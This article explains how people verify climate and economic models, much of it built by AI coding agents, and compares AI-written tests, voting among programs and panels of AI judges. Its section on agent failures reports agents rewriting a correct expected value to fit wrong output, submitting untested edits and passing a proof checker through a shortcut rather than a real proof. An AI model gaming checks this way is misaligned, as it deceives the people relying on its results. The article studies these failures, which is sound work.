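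legoESM matched NEMO less closely in a realistic global ocean. Its surface temperatures, averaged around each circle of latitude, stayed within about 0.3°C of NEMO's over most of the globe but differed by up to 0.9°C near Antarctica. Two versions of legoESM on different grids agreed with each other much better than with NEMO. Gentine and colleagues conclude that the remaining differences come from how legoESM and NEMO formulate the ocean, not from the grid. That is plausible, but a mistake in code shared by both versions of legoESM would produce the same pattern.

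### Guards against duplicated constants and silent defaults

Agents that write code quickly can easily define the same constant in two places. Suppose the ocean code uses 2.5 million joules as the energy needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, while the cloud code releases 2.501 million joules when the water condenses. Both values are reasonable, but about 3 kilograms of rain fall on each square metre of the planet per day, so the model gains about 0.035 watts per square metre with no physical source. That is more than three times the usual tolerance for a climate model, and testing either component alone wouldn't reveal it.

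legoESM's test system includes automatic guards against this. Code may take physical constants only from one central list, and the formula for how much water vapour air can hold only from one shared module. If an agent types in its own value, the test fails.

legoESM offers more than 160 interchangeable schemes, which users choose by name. As another guard, every part of the program that selects a scheme has to stop with an error if it doesn't recognise the name. Otherwise, the program could substitute a standard scheme for a misspelled name without warning. The run would finish and look normal, but the results could be very different. In one test, the errors of legoESM's ten schemes for deep convection, the process behind much tropical rain, varied by a factor of about seven.

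The system also checks that the effects of separate processes add up to the combined effect, apart from rounding. If they do, a scientist who switches off one scheme removes only that scheme's direct contribution. The effects add up because legoESM normally calculates every process from the same starting state. But that method is also how the cloud in the earlier example ended up with −3 grams of water, so a program with that fault would pass the check.

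Each physics module must also have a contract that lists its units, sign conventions, conserved quantities, source in the literature and a simple test case.

A guard can be broken. If it searches the wrong folder for stray constants, it will find none and pass every time. The team therefore added a self-test for each guard to show that it can fail. The natural way to do this is to plant a violation and check that the guard reports it. A guard that passes such a test could still miss other violations. For example, it could detect a stray 9.81 for the strength of gravity but miss 9.8.

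### Large errors in a few ocean cells

The team compared the new model's results with the reference model's cell by cell. The reference model's source code was available, but comparing the two programs line by line didn't work because they divide up the equations differently. The rates of change agreed to three or four digits over the interior of the ocean, but in a few cells next to undersea slopes, the error could be as large as the quantity itself.

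Those cells matter because of the current that circles Antarctica. Wind pushes the current eastward, and the pressure of the water against undersea ridges holds it back. Suppose the current covers 10,000 of the ocean's million cells, the wind pushes each of those 10,000 with a force of 1, and 100 cells beside ridges each push back with a force of 100. Now suppose a new program gets the force in those 100 cells wrong by half and everything else right.

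| Force on the current | Reference model | New program |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | +10,000 | +10,000 |
| Pressure against ridges | −10,000 | −5,000 |
| Sum | 0 | +5,000 |

The current will speed up because half of the force that slows it is missing, even though the two programs agree in 99.99% of cells and the average error is only 0.005 per cell.

Gentine and colleagues found the real errors with term-by-term budgets. They gave both programs the same state of the ocean, added up each term over a region that matters for the circulation, and compared the totals with the reference model's record of those terms. Using the same state is essential because if the new program runs freely, the current speeds up until other forces balance the wind, and the sum returns to zero even though the fault is still there.

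The budgets also helped the team find that fresh water running off the land was missing, that some coefficients had been replaced to keep the program stable, and that the formulas next to boundaries differed from the reference. An agent's fix for one problem can cause another, as the changed coefficients did, and a stable run can make such a fix look like progress. After several rounds of corrections, the simulations followed the reference closely.

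### Lines in the north–south wind

A picture revealed a fault in legoESM's atmosphere that didn't show up in error norms, which reduce the error over the whole globe to one number. One of the model's grids, the cubed sphere, projects the six faces of a cube onto the globe. Small errors where the faces meet left faint lines along the edges of the cube, visible only in the north–south wind.

A rough calculation shows how little a fault at the cube's edges can change an error norm. With 36 × 36 cells on each face, the grid has 7,776 cells, of which 840 touch an edge. Suppose the wind is typically off by 0.5 metres per second everywhere, and the fault adds an unrelated error of 0.1 metres per second in the edge cells. The root-mean-square error, a common norm, rises only from 0.500 to 0.501 metres per second. On a map, however, the outline of a cube is easy to recognise. It should show up well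 in the north–south wind, because the storm test starts with wind blowing only from west to east, which leaves little else in that field to hide the lines.

Removing the lines was difficult even though the agents had a published method and the original code of FV3, an established atmosphere model that uses the same kind of grid. After each revision, the team reran the tests and inspected the wind again. Repeating this process, with AI review and a newer generation of coding agent, eventually removed the lines. For faults of this kind, the test system now requires a comparison of images as well as error norms, but somebody still has to choose the right variable to plot.

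### Few tests for the land

The land model met most of its criteria within a few rounds, but it faced fewer demanding tests, so this is weaker evidence that the model is correct. Many land processes are biological, and modellers describe them with relationships fitted to data. The team could check that the model conserved water and heat in the soil, but much of the rest has no exact solution or standard case to compare against.

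They therefore compared the model with measurements from towers that record the exchange of heat, water and carbon between the land and the air. Early on, too much water evaporated in the model and the soil dried out, so they replaced the evaporation scheme. At the four towers in the final comparison, the model's heat fluxes were 17% higher than the raw measurements. But 22–34% of the energy that should appear in those measurements is missing. After a standard correction for the missing energy, the model's fluxes were 17% lower than the measurements. The true error could be anywhere between these figures, including zero.

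The team also tuned the land surface, which reduced its average temperature error from +1.09 to +0.30°C. They measured the improvement against the dataset they had used for tuning, so it is calibration rather than validation. Agents changed the carbon model's parameters and structure until the starting amounts of carbon looked realistic, so Lenhard's warning about kluges applies.

### What is still wrong

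In the fullest test of the atmosphere model, the team ran it with the land model from 1979 to 2014, using observed sea temperatures. They had not calibrated this version. The first four rows of the table compare its output with observations for December 2001, and the last row comes from a separate run of the land model.

| Quantity, global | legoESM | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature near the surface | 2.5°C too cold | observations |
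| Rain and snow, mm per day | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Sunlight reflected to space, watts per square metre | 90.7 | 108.8 |
| Cloud cover | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| Carbon taken up by plants, billion tonnes per year | 199 | 120–146 from data, 157 in an established land model |

The model reproduced the geographical pattern of temperature well, with an R² of 0.93, but this was much easier because the sea temperatures were supplied. Supplying them also limited the errors caused by the missing clouds. A planet that reflects 18 watts per square metre too little sunlight absorbs that much extra energy, which would strongly warm an ocean whose temperature could change, unless the planet also radiated more heat to space.

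None of the paper's global evaluations couples the atmosphere to an ocean that can respond. The ocean ran with prescribed surface conditions, and the land with prescribed weather. Gentine and colleagues expect the coupled model to have the same hard problems as established coupled models, such as drifting ocean currents. They present legoESM as a demonstration of a new kind of software, not as a finished climate model.

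### What the builders concluded

The agents needed constant direction. Without it, they added features nobody wanted, used computing time on irrelevant tasks and often lost track of the goal. Scientists decided which reference each component should reproduce and when to replace a simple scheme. They also asked for experiments that removed one process at a time to measure its effect. Gentine and colleagues say this slowed the work but believe it greatly improved the result.

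All of this evidence comes from the people who built the model. They chose the test cases, the tolerances and the results to show, and no outside team appears to have published an assessment of legoESM. The closest outside view comes from Gavin (2026), who writes in *AI and climate modeling update*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, that agents translated a full ocean model quickly and without compromising the physics. That was an easier task because the translation had one original to match, while legoESM combines pieces from many models in ways that no single reference covers. legoESM's code is public, though, so other groups can repeat the comparisons.

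Gentine and colleagues conclude from the project that scientists should take the most care to preserve a model's tests, benchmarks and reference data. They argue that source code used to be the main record of what scientists knew about the system being modeled. Agents can now regenerate code with little effort, and the tests, benchmarks and data increasingly contain that knowledge.

The evidence for this claim is stronger for the atmosphere and ocean than for the land. Shared test cases gave the agents clear targets for the atmosphere, but much of the relevant knowledge about the land has never been turned into tests. The old code also remains valuable, because NEMO and other working models supplied the correct answers for the ocean. A research centre that kept only its tests would lose the means of making new ones.

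At the Columbia meeting, Ignacio Lopez Gomez of Google Research said that "too much work" is no longer an excuse for leaving out tests, because agents can write them. Deciding what to test is harder to delegate. At the same meeting, Gentine said that his own intuition came from hands-on experience, and he worried about how junior scientists who work through agents will develop it.

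## Can AI check models that AI has built?

The builders of legoESM had one AI review another's code, but they didn't publish how many errors the reviewer found or missed. For smaller programs, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) scored 15 language models separately on writing scientific code and on writing tests for it.

The 17 tasks come from finite-element analysis, which divides an object such as a metal plate into many small pieces and calculates how they deform together. Each model attempted every task five times and could not run anything. A program had to match a reference implementation on a set of inputs. A test had to accept the reference implementation and reject every faulty program the researchers had prepared for it.

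| Model | Correct programs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 34.7% |

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct programs of all 15 models, but only half of its tests worked. GPT-5.6 Luna came third on tests, although nearly half of its programs were wrong. A modeller who needs an AI to check code therefore shouldn't assume that the one that writes the best code will also check it well. The test scores may also overstate how well the models would do in real work, because the researchers told them what each test should examine, which someone would normally have to decide first.

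### Why wrong programs pass their own tests

Six of the models then worked as coding agents, which could run, test and fix their programs before submitting them. With the simpler of two set-ups, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of succeeding all three times. The gap can be much wider on a single task. If three of five attempts succeed, any three of the five include at least one success, but only one of the ten possible groups of three contains only successes. The stricter figure matters more to a modeller without a reference implementation, who can't tell which attempts are correct.

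In 249 runs, an agent submitted an incorrect program after checking it. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in the agents' checks into six kinds, and many runs had more than one kind.

| Weakness | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for moving solids only on a cube lined up with the axes. The program failed on a distorted shape. |
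| Tests check only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix, among other things, as proof that its formulas were right. Its program also failed on a distorted shape. |
| Test and program share an error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread the meaning of a material parameter and used the misreading in both the program and the expected results. |
| Agent changes the test to fit the program | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
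| Agent edits the program after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula for permanent deformation and submitted it untested. The accumulated total came out negative. |
| Tolerance is too loose | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. |

Like the fluid between two plates, the cube is a poor test because many of the terms that describe its shape are zero. Many wrong formulas also pass a symmetry test, just as they pass a conservation check.

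These percentages come only from runs that failed. Agents that succeeded may have tested just as narrowly and been lucky, so the figures don't show how much difference better tests would have made. AI also did most of the sorting. Three AI judges read each run and chose identical labels in only 104 of the 249 cases, and GPT-6 Astra settled the rest.

### A test that repeats the fault

The epidemic program with the swapped rates shows how a test can share a program's error. The program uses 1/3 per day for recovery and 0.2 for progression, the reverse of what the specification requires. Suppose the agent that wrote the program also writes a test using the final-size equation. The equation requires R0, so the test reads the transmission and recovery rates from the program and divides the first by the second: 0.5 ÷ (1/3) = 1.5. The equation and the program both give a final size of 58%, so the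 test passes.

Any other test that takes its rates from the program has the same problem.

| Quantity | Program's output | Expected, with rates from the program | Expected, with rates from the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the town infected | 58% | 58% | 89% |
| Early doubling time | 12.3 days | 12.3 days | 4.7 days |
| Mean infectious period | 3 days | 3 days | 5 days |

The tests in the third column would catch some faults, such as the missing division by N, because the whole town would be infected in the simulation instead of 58% of it. But they can never catch a wrong rate. An agent that copied the rates from the specification into its test would find that fault immediately, unless it had misread the specification, which is a reason to have someone else write the test.

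### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues tried this with two agents, a coder and a tester. The coder wrote the program. The tester received the specification and a compiled version of the program, which it could run but not read, so it could not copy a rate from the code. It kept its tests from one version to the next and sent comments to the coder. Only the tester could approve the final program, which also prevented untested last-minute edits.

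The chance that three attempts would all succeed was 88.8% when GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them, and 84.7% when they swapped roles. It was 78.8% for the best single agent in the study.

In one run, Astra's tests exposed errors in a program Fable had written to simulate a rubber-like material. The first version matched a known exact solution almost perfectly, but it failed seven of Astra's 15 tests, which used other loads and other divisions of the material into pieces. Fable corrected one formula, which left four failures. Astra then moved every point on the material's edge sideways by the same distance. The inside should have moved with the edge but didn't, and Fable traced this to a wrong derivative. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's checks and matched the reference implementation.

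This is promising, but the researchers never ran Fable 5.1 or Astra as single agents, so some of the improvement over the best single agent may come from stronger models rather than from separating the roles.

Of the 170 programs that the two pairings submitted, 16 were wrong, and the tester had approved them all. The tester mostly failed on the same hard problem as the coder, which was working out the formulas for an unusual kind of triangular piece. Fifteen of the 16 wrong programs came from two tasks that required the agents to do this themselves. When the researchers supplied the formulas, the agents completed the larger of the two tasks every time.

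Both models had perfect scores for those formulas in the earlier part of the study, where every test they wrote accepted the reference implementation and rejected the faults a researcher had planted. A perfect score on planted faults therefore didn't mean that a model would catch the mistakes a coding agent really makes.

### Do separate programs fail separately?

Engineers have long tried to protect against faults by having different people write the same program and comparing the results. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the flaps and slats on its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed. With three or more programs, the majority can outvote a faulty one. The calculations behind this method usually assumed that separately written programs fail independently, so that one program's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

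In 1984, Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Twenty-seven students at two universities, working alone from the same specification, each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted programs only after they passed 200 tests, then ran every program on a million random cases.

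Twenty-three of the 27 programs were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle, and more than one student forgot the same one. All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people make mistakes in the same places.

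Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had misdescribed it. They had originally claimed that voting may help less than the theory predicts, not that it fails, and the claim concerned only one small program.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI. They tried 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 then made no mistakes in a million cases, compared with six of the students' programs. But the other 21 failed together on 429 cases, when about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent.

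Most of the shared failures came from one geometric test. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

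Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. A vote among three can go wrong only if at least two programs fail on the same input, so the remaining failures were shared.

A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern when 12 models were given 224 short programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Changing the programming language or the wording of the request mattered much less than changing the model.

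### How many opinions is a panel worth?

A modeller might instead ask several AI systems to read the code and vote on whether it is right. Statisticians have a formula for how much such a panel is worth. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are always wrong together, the panel carries about as much information as

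k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were compared with the majority of 100 people. The correlation between judges was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges at this correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

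Kohli's judges included models as old as GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer errors, but they have more of those errors in common. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two answers to a question was better.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
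| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models come from different companies, but their errors are similar enough that together they are equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models made the errors more varied, but the large mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than the three leading models, so adding more independent judges is only useful if they are also good.

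None of these judges was checking a simulation, so the exact figures may not apply to simulations. Unlike a judge that only reads code, a tester can run the program and compare its output with an exact solution, and the result of that comparison doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The tester's blind spots still affect which comparisons it makes and what it expects to see.

### Known errors in economic theory

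Checking a model can also mean checking the mathematics behind it. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, tried this on four published papers, each with an error he had helped find or correct.

The hardest was a 1985 paper on asset bubbles by Jean Tirole, who later won the Nobel prize, and more than 2,000 works cite it. One of its results states when an economy must have a bubble. The proof assumes that once an asset's income becomes negligible compared with the economy, the interest rate must settle at its usual long-run level. But the interest rate could rise without limit while the economy's capital shrinks to nothing. Toda and a co-author published a counterexample in May 2026.

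Later that month, Toda asked Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and Refine, a service that checks papers for $50 each, about the proof. All four initially accepted the result. Refine also listed several problems, but Toda found none serious. ChatGPT asked for a missing detail, but in the wrong place. When Toda questioned the faulty step, ChatGPT agreed that it was unjustified, and after several more prompts it produced a counterexample with a complete proof. The counterexample differed from the published one, and Toda had switched off web search, so ChatGPT probably didn't copy it.

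ChatGPT Pro did better on a 1992 paper by Narayana Kocherlakota. The paper's faulty proof assumed that if a sequence of numbers never settles down, it must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. The sequence sin(√t) is a counterexample because it swings between −1 and 1 forever, but in smaller and smaller steps. ChatGPT found the error on the first question, gave a similar example and supplied a proof that Toda considers more elegant than the published correction. Claude and Gemini saw the problem only after he challenged them. But the correction had been public since 2023, so ChatGPT may have learned it in training.

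Toda concludes that AI cannot yet refute economic theory on its own, but that a competent economist working with a leading model can do better than ordinary peer review. The first conclusion may already be out of date, since it describes models from the spring of 2026. It also slightly understates what ChatGPT can do, given the Kocherlakota result. But Toda told the models which proposition to check, and a modeller who doesn't suspect an error wouldn't know which one to choose.

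### Cheap checks and false alarms

The best argument for AI checkers is that people can't check everything AI now produces. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) let groups of agents work on theoretical problems for a few weeks, and they estimate that fully reviewing the results would take them months. Human reviewers also miss many errors. In the controlled trials that the paper cites, reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in a manuscript.

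AI checking is cheap by comparison. The 85 runs with Astra as the coder and Fable as the tester cost $65.72, or about 77 cents for each finished program. At that price, a checker can examine every program after every edit. AI models are also quickly improving at the skills that checking requires. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10% and the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 65%. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a failure by one model is evidence only about that model at that date. That seems right for skill, but shared errors may not go away as models improve, because the better judges in Hossain and colleagues' comparison shared more of them.

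AI checkers are also better at catching some kinds of fault than others. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which automated verifiers caught nearly all planted execution failures when they had the logs, but fewer mismatches between the code and the paper it was meant to implement. Most silent failures are mismatches of this sort. Agents can also get around a check. In another project Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, 34 of 71 tasks passed a computer proof checker through a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof.

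AI checkers also raise false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 programs are wrong, a checker that flags 80% of the wrong programs and 10% of the right ones will raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. A person who investigates them all will find nothing wrong about 70% of the time. An agent that trusts every alarm can do more harm than a tired reviewer, because it may change correct work. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, changed correct MooseBench files to match its own misreadings.

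A modeller can limit this problem by accepting an alarm only if it comes with evidence that someone else can check. For a proof, that could be a counterexample such as sin(√t), and for a program, an input, the actual and expected outputs, and the line of the specification that the expected output is based on. For the exchanged rates, that line would give the recovery rate as 0.2, and a person could confirm the fault in a minute. An approval is much harder to check, because the model might fail a test that the AI didn't think of.

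## Which checks have caught errors that mattered?

Most of the detection rates so far come from faults that researchers planted or from tasks with a known answer. There are fewer examples of mistakes in published models that governments and banks relied on, but they give a better idea of what real faults look like. People built the models in the cases that follow.

### One country in a climate-damage study

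In April 2024, Nature published a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). They used past weather and economic data for regions within countries to estimate how heat and rain affect growth. They projected that climate change would leave the world economy 19% smaller by mid-century than it would otherwise be, and about 62% smaller by 2100 under high emissions. Earlier estimates were about a third as large. The NGFS, a network of 147 central banks and financial supervisors, had built the results into its long-term scenarios (NGFS, 2025).

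Solomon Hsiang of Stanford University and the graduate students Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan used a leave-one-out test to find a fault in a climate study. According to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*, they repeated the calculation with a different country missing each time. For most countries, this made little difference. Without Uzbekistan, however, the projected loss fell from 62% to 23% for 2100 and from 19% to 6% for 2050. The study's data showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost 90% in 2000 and some of its regions growing by over 90% in 2010. World Bank figures for the past 40 years range from a 0.2% fall to 7.7% growth.

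One bad number can outweigh many good ones. Suppose there are 100 observations of growth, with 3% in each of 50 normal years and 2% in each of 50 hot years, so heat lowers growth by one percentage point. If an error changes one hot-year figure to −90%, the hot-year average falls to 0.16%, and heat appears to lower growth by 2.84 points. Leaving out any of the other 99 observations hardly changes that estimate, but leaving out the bad one brings it back to one point.

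PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to a currency conversion. Someone had converted the 1995–1999 figures at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from Uzbekistan's statistical agency, so the data jumped where the two sources met. A units check would have missed this error unless it treated market-rate dollars and price-adjusted dollars as different units.

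One of Nature's reviewers had doubted the size of the losses, writing "I have a hard time in believing the results", but approved the paper after an exchange with the authors. The doubt was reasonable, but it didn't lead anyone to the faulty rows.

The authors corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth figures that spanned a change of source, and added a term to control for economic trends unrelated to climate. Their estimate for mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) gives yearly damage by then as $32 trillion, down from $38 trillion. That is about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, down from six times. The authors also report that the result without Uzbekistan now falls within their main range of uncertainty.

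Hsiang objected to "changing the setup of an experiment" to get a wanted answer. The authors had to correct the data, and the test without Uzbekistan doesn't show that 6% is right. But they also changed the method, and PIK's summary gives only the combined effect. Separate results for the corrected data under the old method, and for each added control, would show how much of the 17% depends on the changes in method.

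A different criticism, from Schötz (2025) in *Matters Arising*, was that the study had underestimated its uncertainty because neighbouring regions tend to boom and slump together. Twenty regions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 contain about as much information as two independent ones, by the same formula as for a panel of judges. The authors widened their likely range from 11–29% to 6–31% by allowing for correlations within 500 km. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that this still ignored strong correlations between more distant regions in the same economic zone. PIK (2025) told the same outlet that correlations faded with distance, and that the authors had also shown results with a 1,000 km limit and with regions grouped by country.

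The authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 because the changes were too large for a correction. The error had gone uncorrected for almost 16 months when the criticism appeared. NGFS had warned its users in August 2025, and planned a new method for the scenarios due at the end of 2026.

### Five countries missing from an average

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that rich countries grew much more slowly once their public debt passed 90% of yearly output. They reported average growth of −0.1% a year above that level, and politicians in the United States and Europe cited the finding to argue for spending cuts. About three years later, Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, could not reproduce the figure from public data, so he asked for and received the original spreadsheet.

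The formula for the average left out the first five of the 20 countries in alphabetical order, from Australia to Denmark. Of these, only Belgium had any high-debt years in the data used, and including it would have raised the average by about 0.3 points. Most of the discrepancy arose because Reinhart and Rogoff had also left out some early years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and had given every country equal weight, however many high-debt years it had. A single bad year in New Zealand therefore counted as much as 19 years in Britain. Herndon and his teachers Michael Ash and Robert Pollin included the missing years, gave each year equal weight, and got an average of 2.2%.

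A leave-one-out test would have shown how much the result depended on New Zealand. The seven averages in the formula were 2.9 for Greece, 2.4 for Ireland, 1.0 for Italy, 0.7 for Japan, −7.9 for New Zealand, 2.4 for Britain and −2.0 for the United States. Without New Zealand, the overall average rises from −0.1% to 1.2%. Leaving out any other country changes it by half a point at most. But this test can't reveal that Belgium is missing, because it only removes countries that are already in the formula. A count would have revealed the omission, since 20 countries went into the spreadsheet and only 15 reached the average.

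Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the spreadsheet error but defended their weighting. They correctly pointed out that growth was still lower at high debt in the corrected figures, at 2.2% for countries with debts above 90% of GDP against 3.2% for those with debts of 60–90%. But the sudden drop at 90% disappeared. Economists can defend equal weighting as a modelling choice, and checking the code would not settle whether it was the right one.

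### A formula that comes close to dividing by zero

The US government used FUND, one of the climate-economy models in which the climate warmed too slowly, to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In *Climate damages in the FUND model*, Ackerman and Munitz (2012) added switches to the program to turn off each of its 15 categories of damage in turn. They found that FUND projected a net benefit to farming from climate change, and that the total of all other damage was slightly larger than this benefit.

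This makes the overall result sensitive to errors in the farming component. If farming gains 10 and everything else loses 12, the net loss is 2. A 10% error in the farming figure would change that loss by half.

The farming component has a weak spot of its own. According to the documentation of FUND, the effect of the level of warming on a region's crops is

crop change = aT + bT²

where T is global warming since pre-industrial times in °C. Two conditions fix a and b. The curve must have its turning point at the region's optimal temperature, T_opt, which requires a = −2bT_opt. At 3.2°C of warming, it must also match a benchmark K taken from earlier studies. Combining the two conditions gives

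b = K / (10.24 − 6.4 × T_opt)

The denominator is zero when T_opt is 1.6°C. The curve starts at zero when there is no warming and is symmetric about the optimum, so with an optimum of 1.6°C it must return to zero at 3.2°C and can't also equal K there. The table shows what happens near that point if the benchmark is a 1% gain.

| Optimal warming, °C | Denominator | Crop change at 1.6°C of warming |
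|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.84 | −0.2% |
| 1.5 | 0.64 | −3.5% |
| 1.59 | 0.064 | −39.5% |
| 1.61 | −0.064 | +40.5% |
| 1.7 | −0.64 | +4.5% |
| 3.0 | −8.96 | +0.8% |

Below 1.6°C, the formula also turns the supposed optimum into the worst temperature for crops.

A run with best-guess values might never come near this point, but economists also run FUND many times with randomly drawn parameters. Ackerman and Munitz found that values close to the dangerous one were quite likely in those runs. The 95% range for the optimal temperature ran from 17°C below current temperatures to 17°C above, which they considered physically implausible. If the optimum follows a bell curve of that width centred on zero, about nine draws in 10,000 fall within 0.01°C of 1.6°C. Those few draws can dominate the average, and adding more runs doesn't stabilize it.

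The formula passes a units check, and repeating the runs with the same random numbers gives the same average. Repeating them with different random numbers could have revealed the problem, because the averages would have disagreed.

Richard Tol, who originally developed FUND, rejected the criticism. In *Debating climate economics* (2016), a reply to a later article by Ackerman and Munitz, he argued that the two had raised no new concerns, had highlighted FUND's strengths rather than its weaknesses, and were repeating old mistakes. He also listed a few improvements to FUND that they had prompted. By then the dispute had become so bitter that dozens of economists, including DICE's creator William Nordhaus, had signed a statement calling the original article a legitimate, peer-reviewed contribution, according to Ackerman's *The Tol controversy*. Tol may be right that the critics misjudged the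 model as a whole, but anyone with the equations can check the denominator using algebra.

### An ice age that was too cold

A climate model's equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming it eventually produces if carbon dioxide doubles. *Constraining the climate sensitivity in CESM2* gives 5.3°C for CESM2, the version of the Community Earth System Model released in 2018, compared with 3–4°C for its two predecessors. The higher figure could have been an improvement, since nobody knows the true value.

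The 20th century is a poor test of a climate model's sensitivity, which is how much the model warms when carbon dioxide doubles. A model that reacts too strongly to greenhouse gases can still match past temperatures if it also reacts too strongly to the cooling effect of air pollution. Scientists therefore ran CESM2 for the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, and its results were much too cold. Evidence such as ocean sediments puts the global average then at about 6°C colder than in pre-industrial times. If the ice sheets and lower greenhouse gases together had about twice the effect of doubled carbon dioxide, in the opposite direction, a sensitivity of 3°C implies 6°C of cooling, while CESM2's sensitivity of 5.3°C implies 10.6°C.

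That result showed that something was wrong, but not where. *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations* (2022) describes how a team swapped versions of the cloud schemes in the atmosphere model and traced the excess cooling to new schemes for cloud droplets and ice. The program contained an inappropriate limit on the number of ice particles in a cloud. Removing it and shortening the time steps for the cloud calculations eliminated most of the excess. The revised model has a sensitivity of about 4°C.

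A cloud usually reflects more sunlight when its ice turns to liquid, which restrains warming. A model that starts with too little ice loses part of this effect. In *Perturbing parameters to understand cloud contributions to climate change* (2023), clouds added 0.56 watts per square metre for each degree of warming in a version with the limit and 0.36 in the revised version. The runs also differed in other ways, including sea temperatures and greenhouse gases, so the limit may not explain the whole difference. High clouds still had an unusually strong effect after the revision.

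Checking the units or the total amount of water wouldn't have revealed the limit, because it changed neither. An exact rerun would have repeated it, and comparing the code with the equations wouldn't have helped either if the limit was part of the intended scheme.

*ClimateBench v2.0* (2026), a set of tests for climate models, requires the ice-age simulation, partly because of this case. The requirement is sensible, but once modellers adjust the clouds in their models to get the ice age right, as the CESM2 team did, the ice age becomes part of the calibration and they need another period for validation.

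### Tests that change something

The table compares the four cases. Its last three columns show whether a routine check could have exposed the fault.

| Fault | Stood for | Exposed by | Units | Conservation | Identical rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uzbekistan's output | 16 months | leaving out each country | only with two kinds of dollar | no | no |
| Missing countries | 3 years | an outsider with the spreadsheet | no | only by counting countries | no |
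| FUND's denominator | unclear, public in 2012 | examining the range of a parameter | no | no | no |
| Limit on cloud ice | about 4 years | simulating an ice age, then swapping schemes | no | no | no |

An identical rerun could not have caught any of these errors. In three cases, the successful test was to change something, such as the countries included, the parameters or the climate, and see how far the result moved. Such tests resemble metamorphic relations but depend more on judgement, because no theorem limits how much Uzbekistan may affect a world estimate. A large shift is a reason to examine the data, and in the Uzbekistan case a comparison with World Bank figures established the error.

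Outsiders could find faults in the damage study and the debt spreadsheet because they had the files, as they did with CovidSim. They also had a reason to doubt the results, and the original authors may not have had one.

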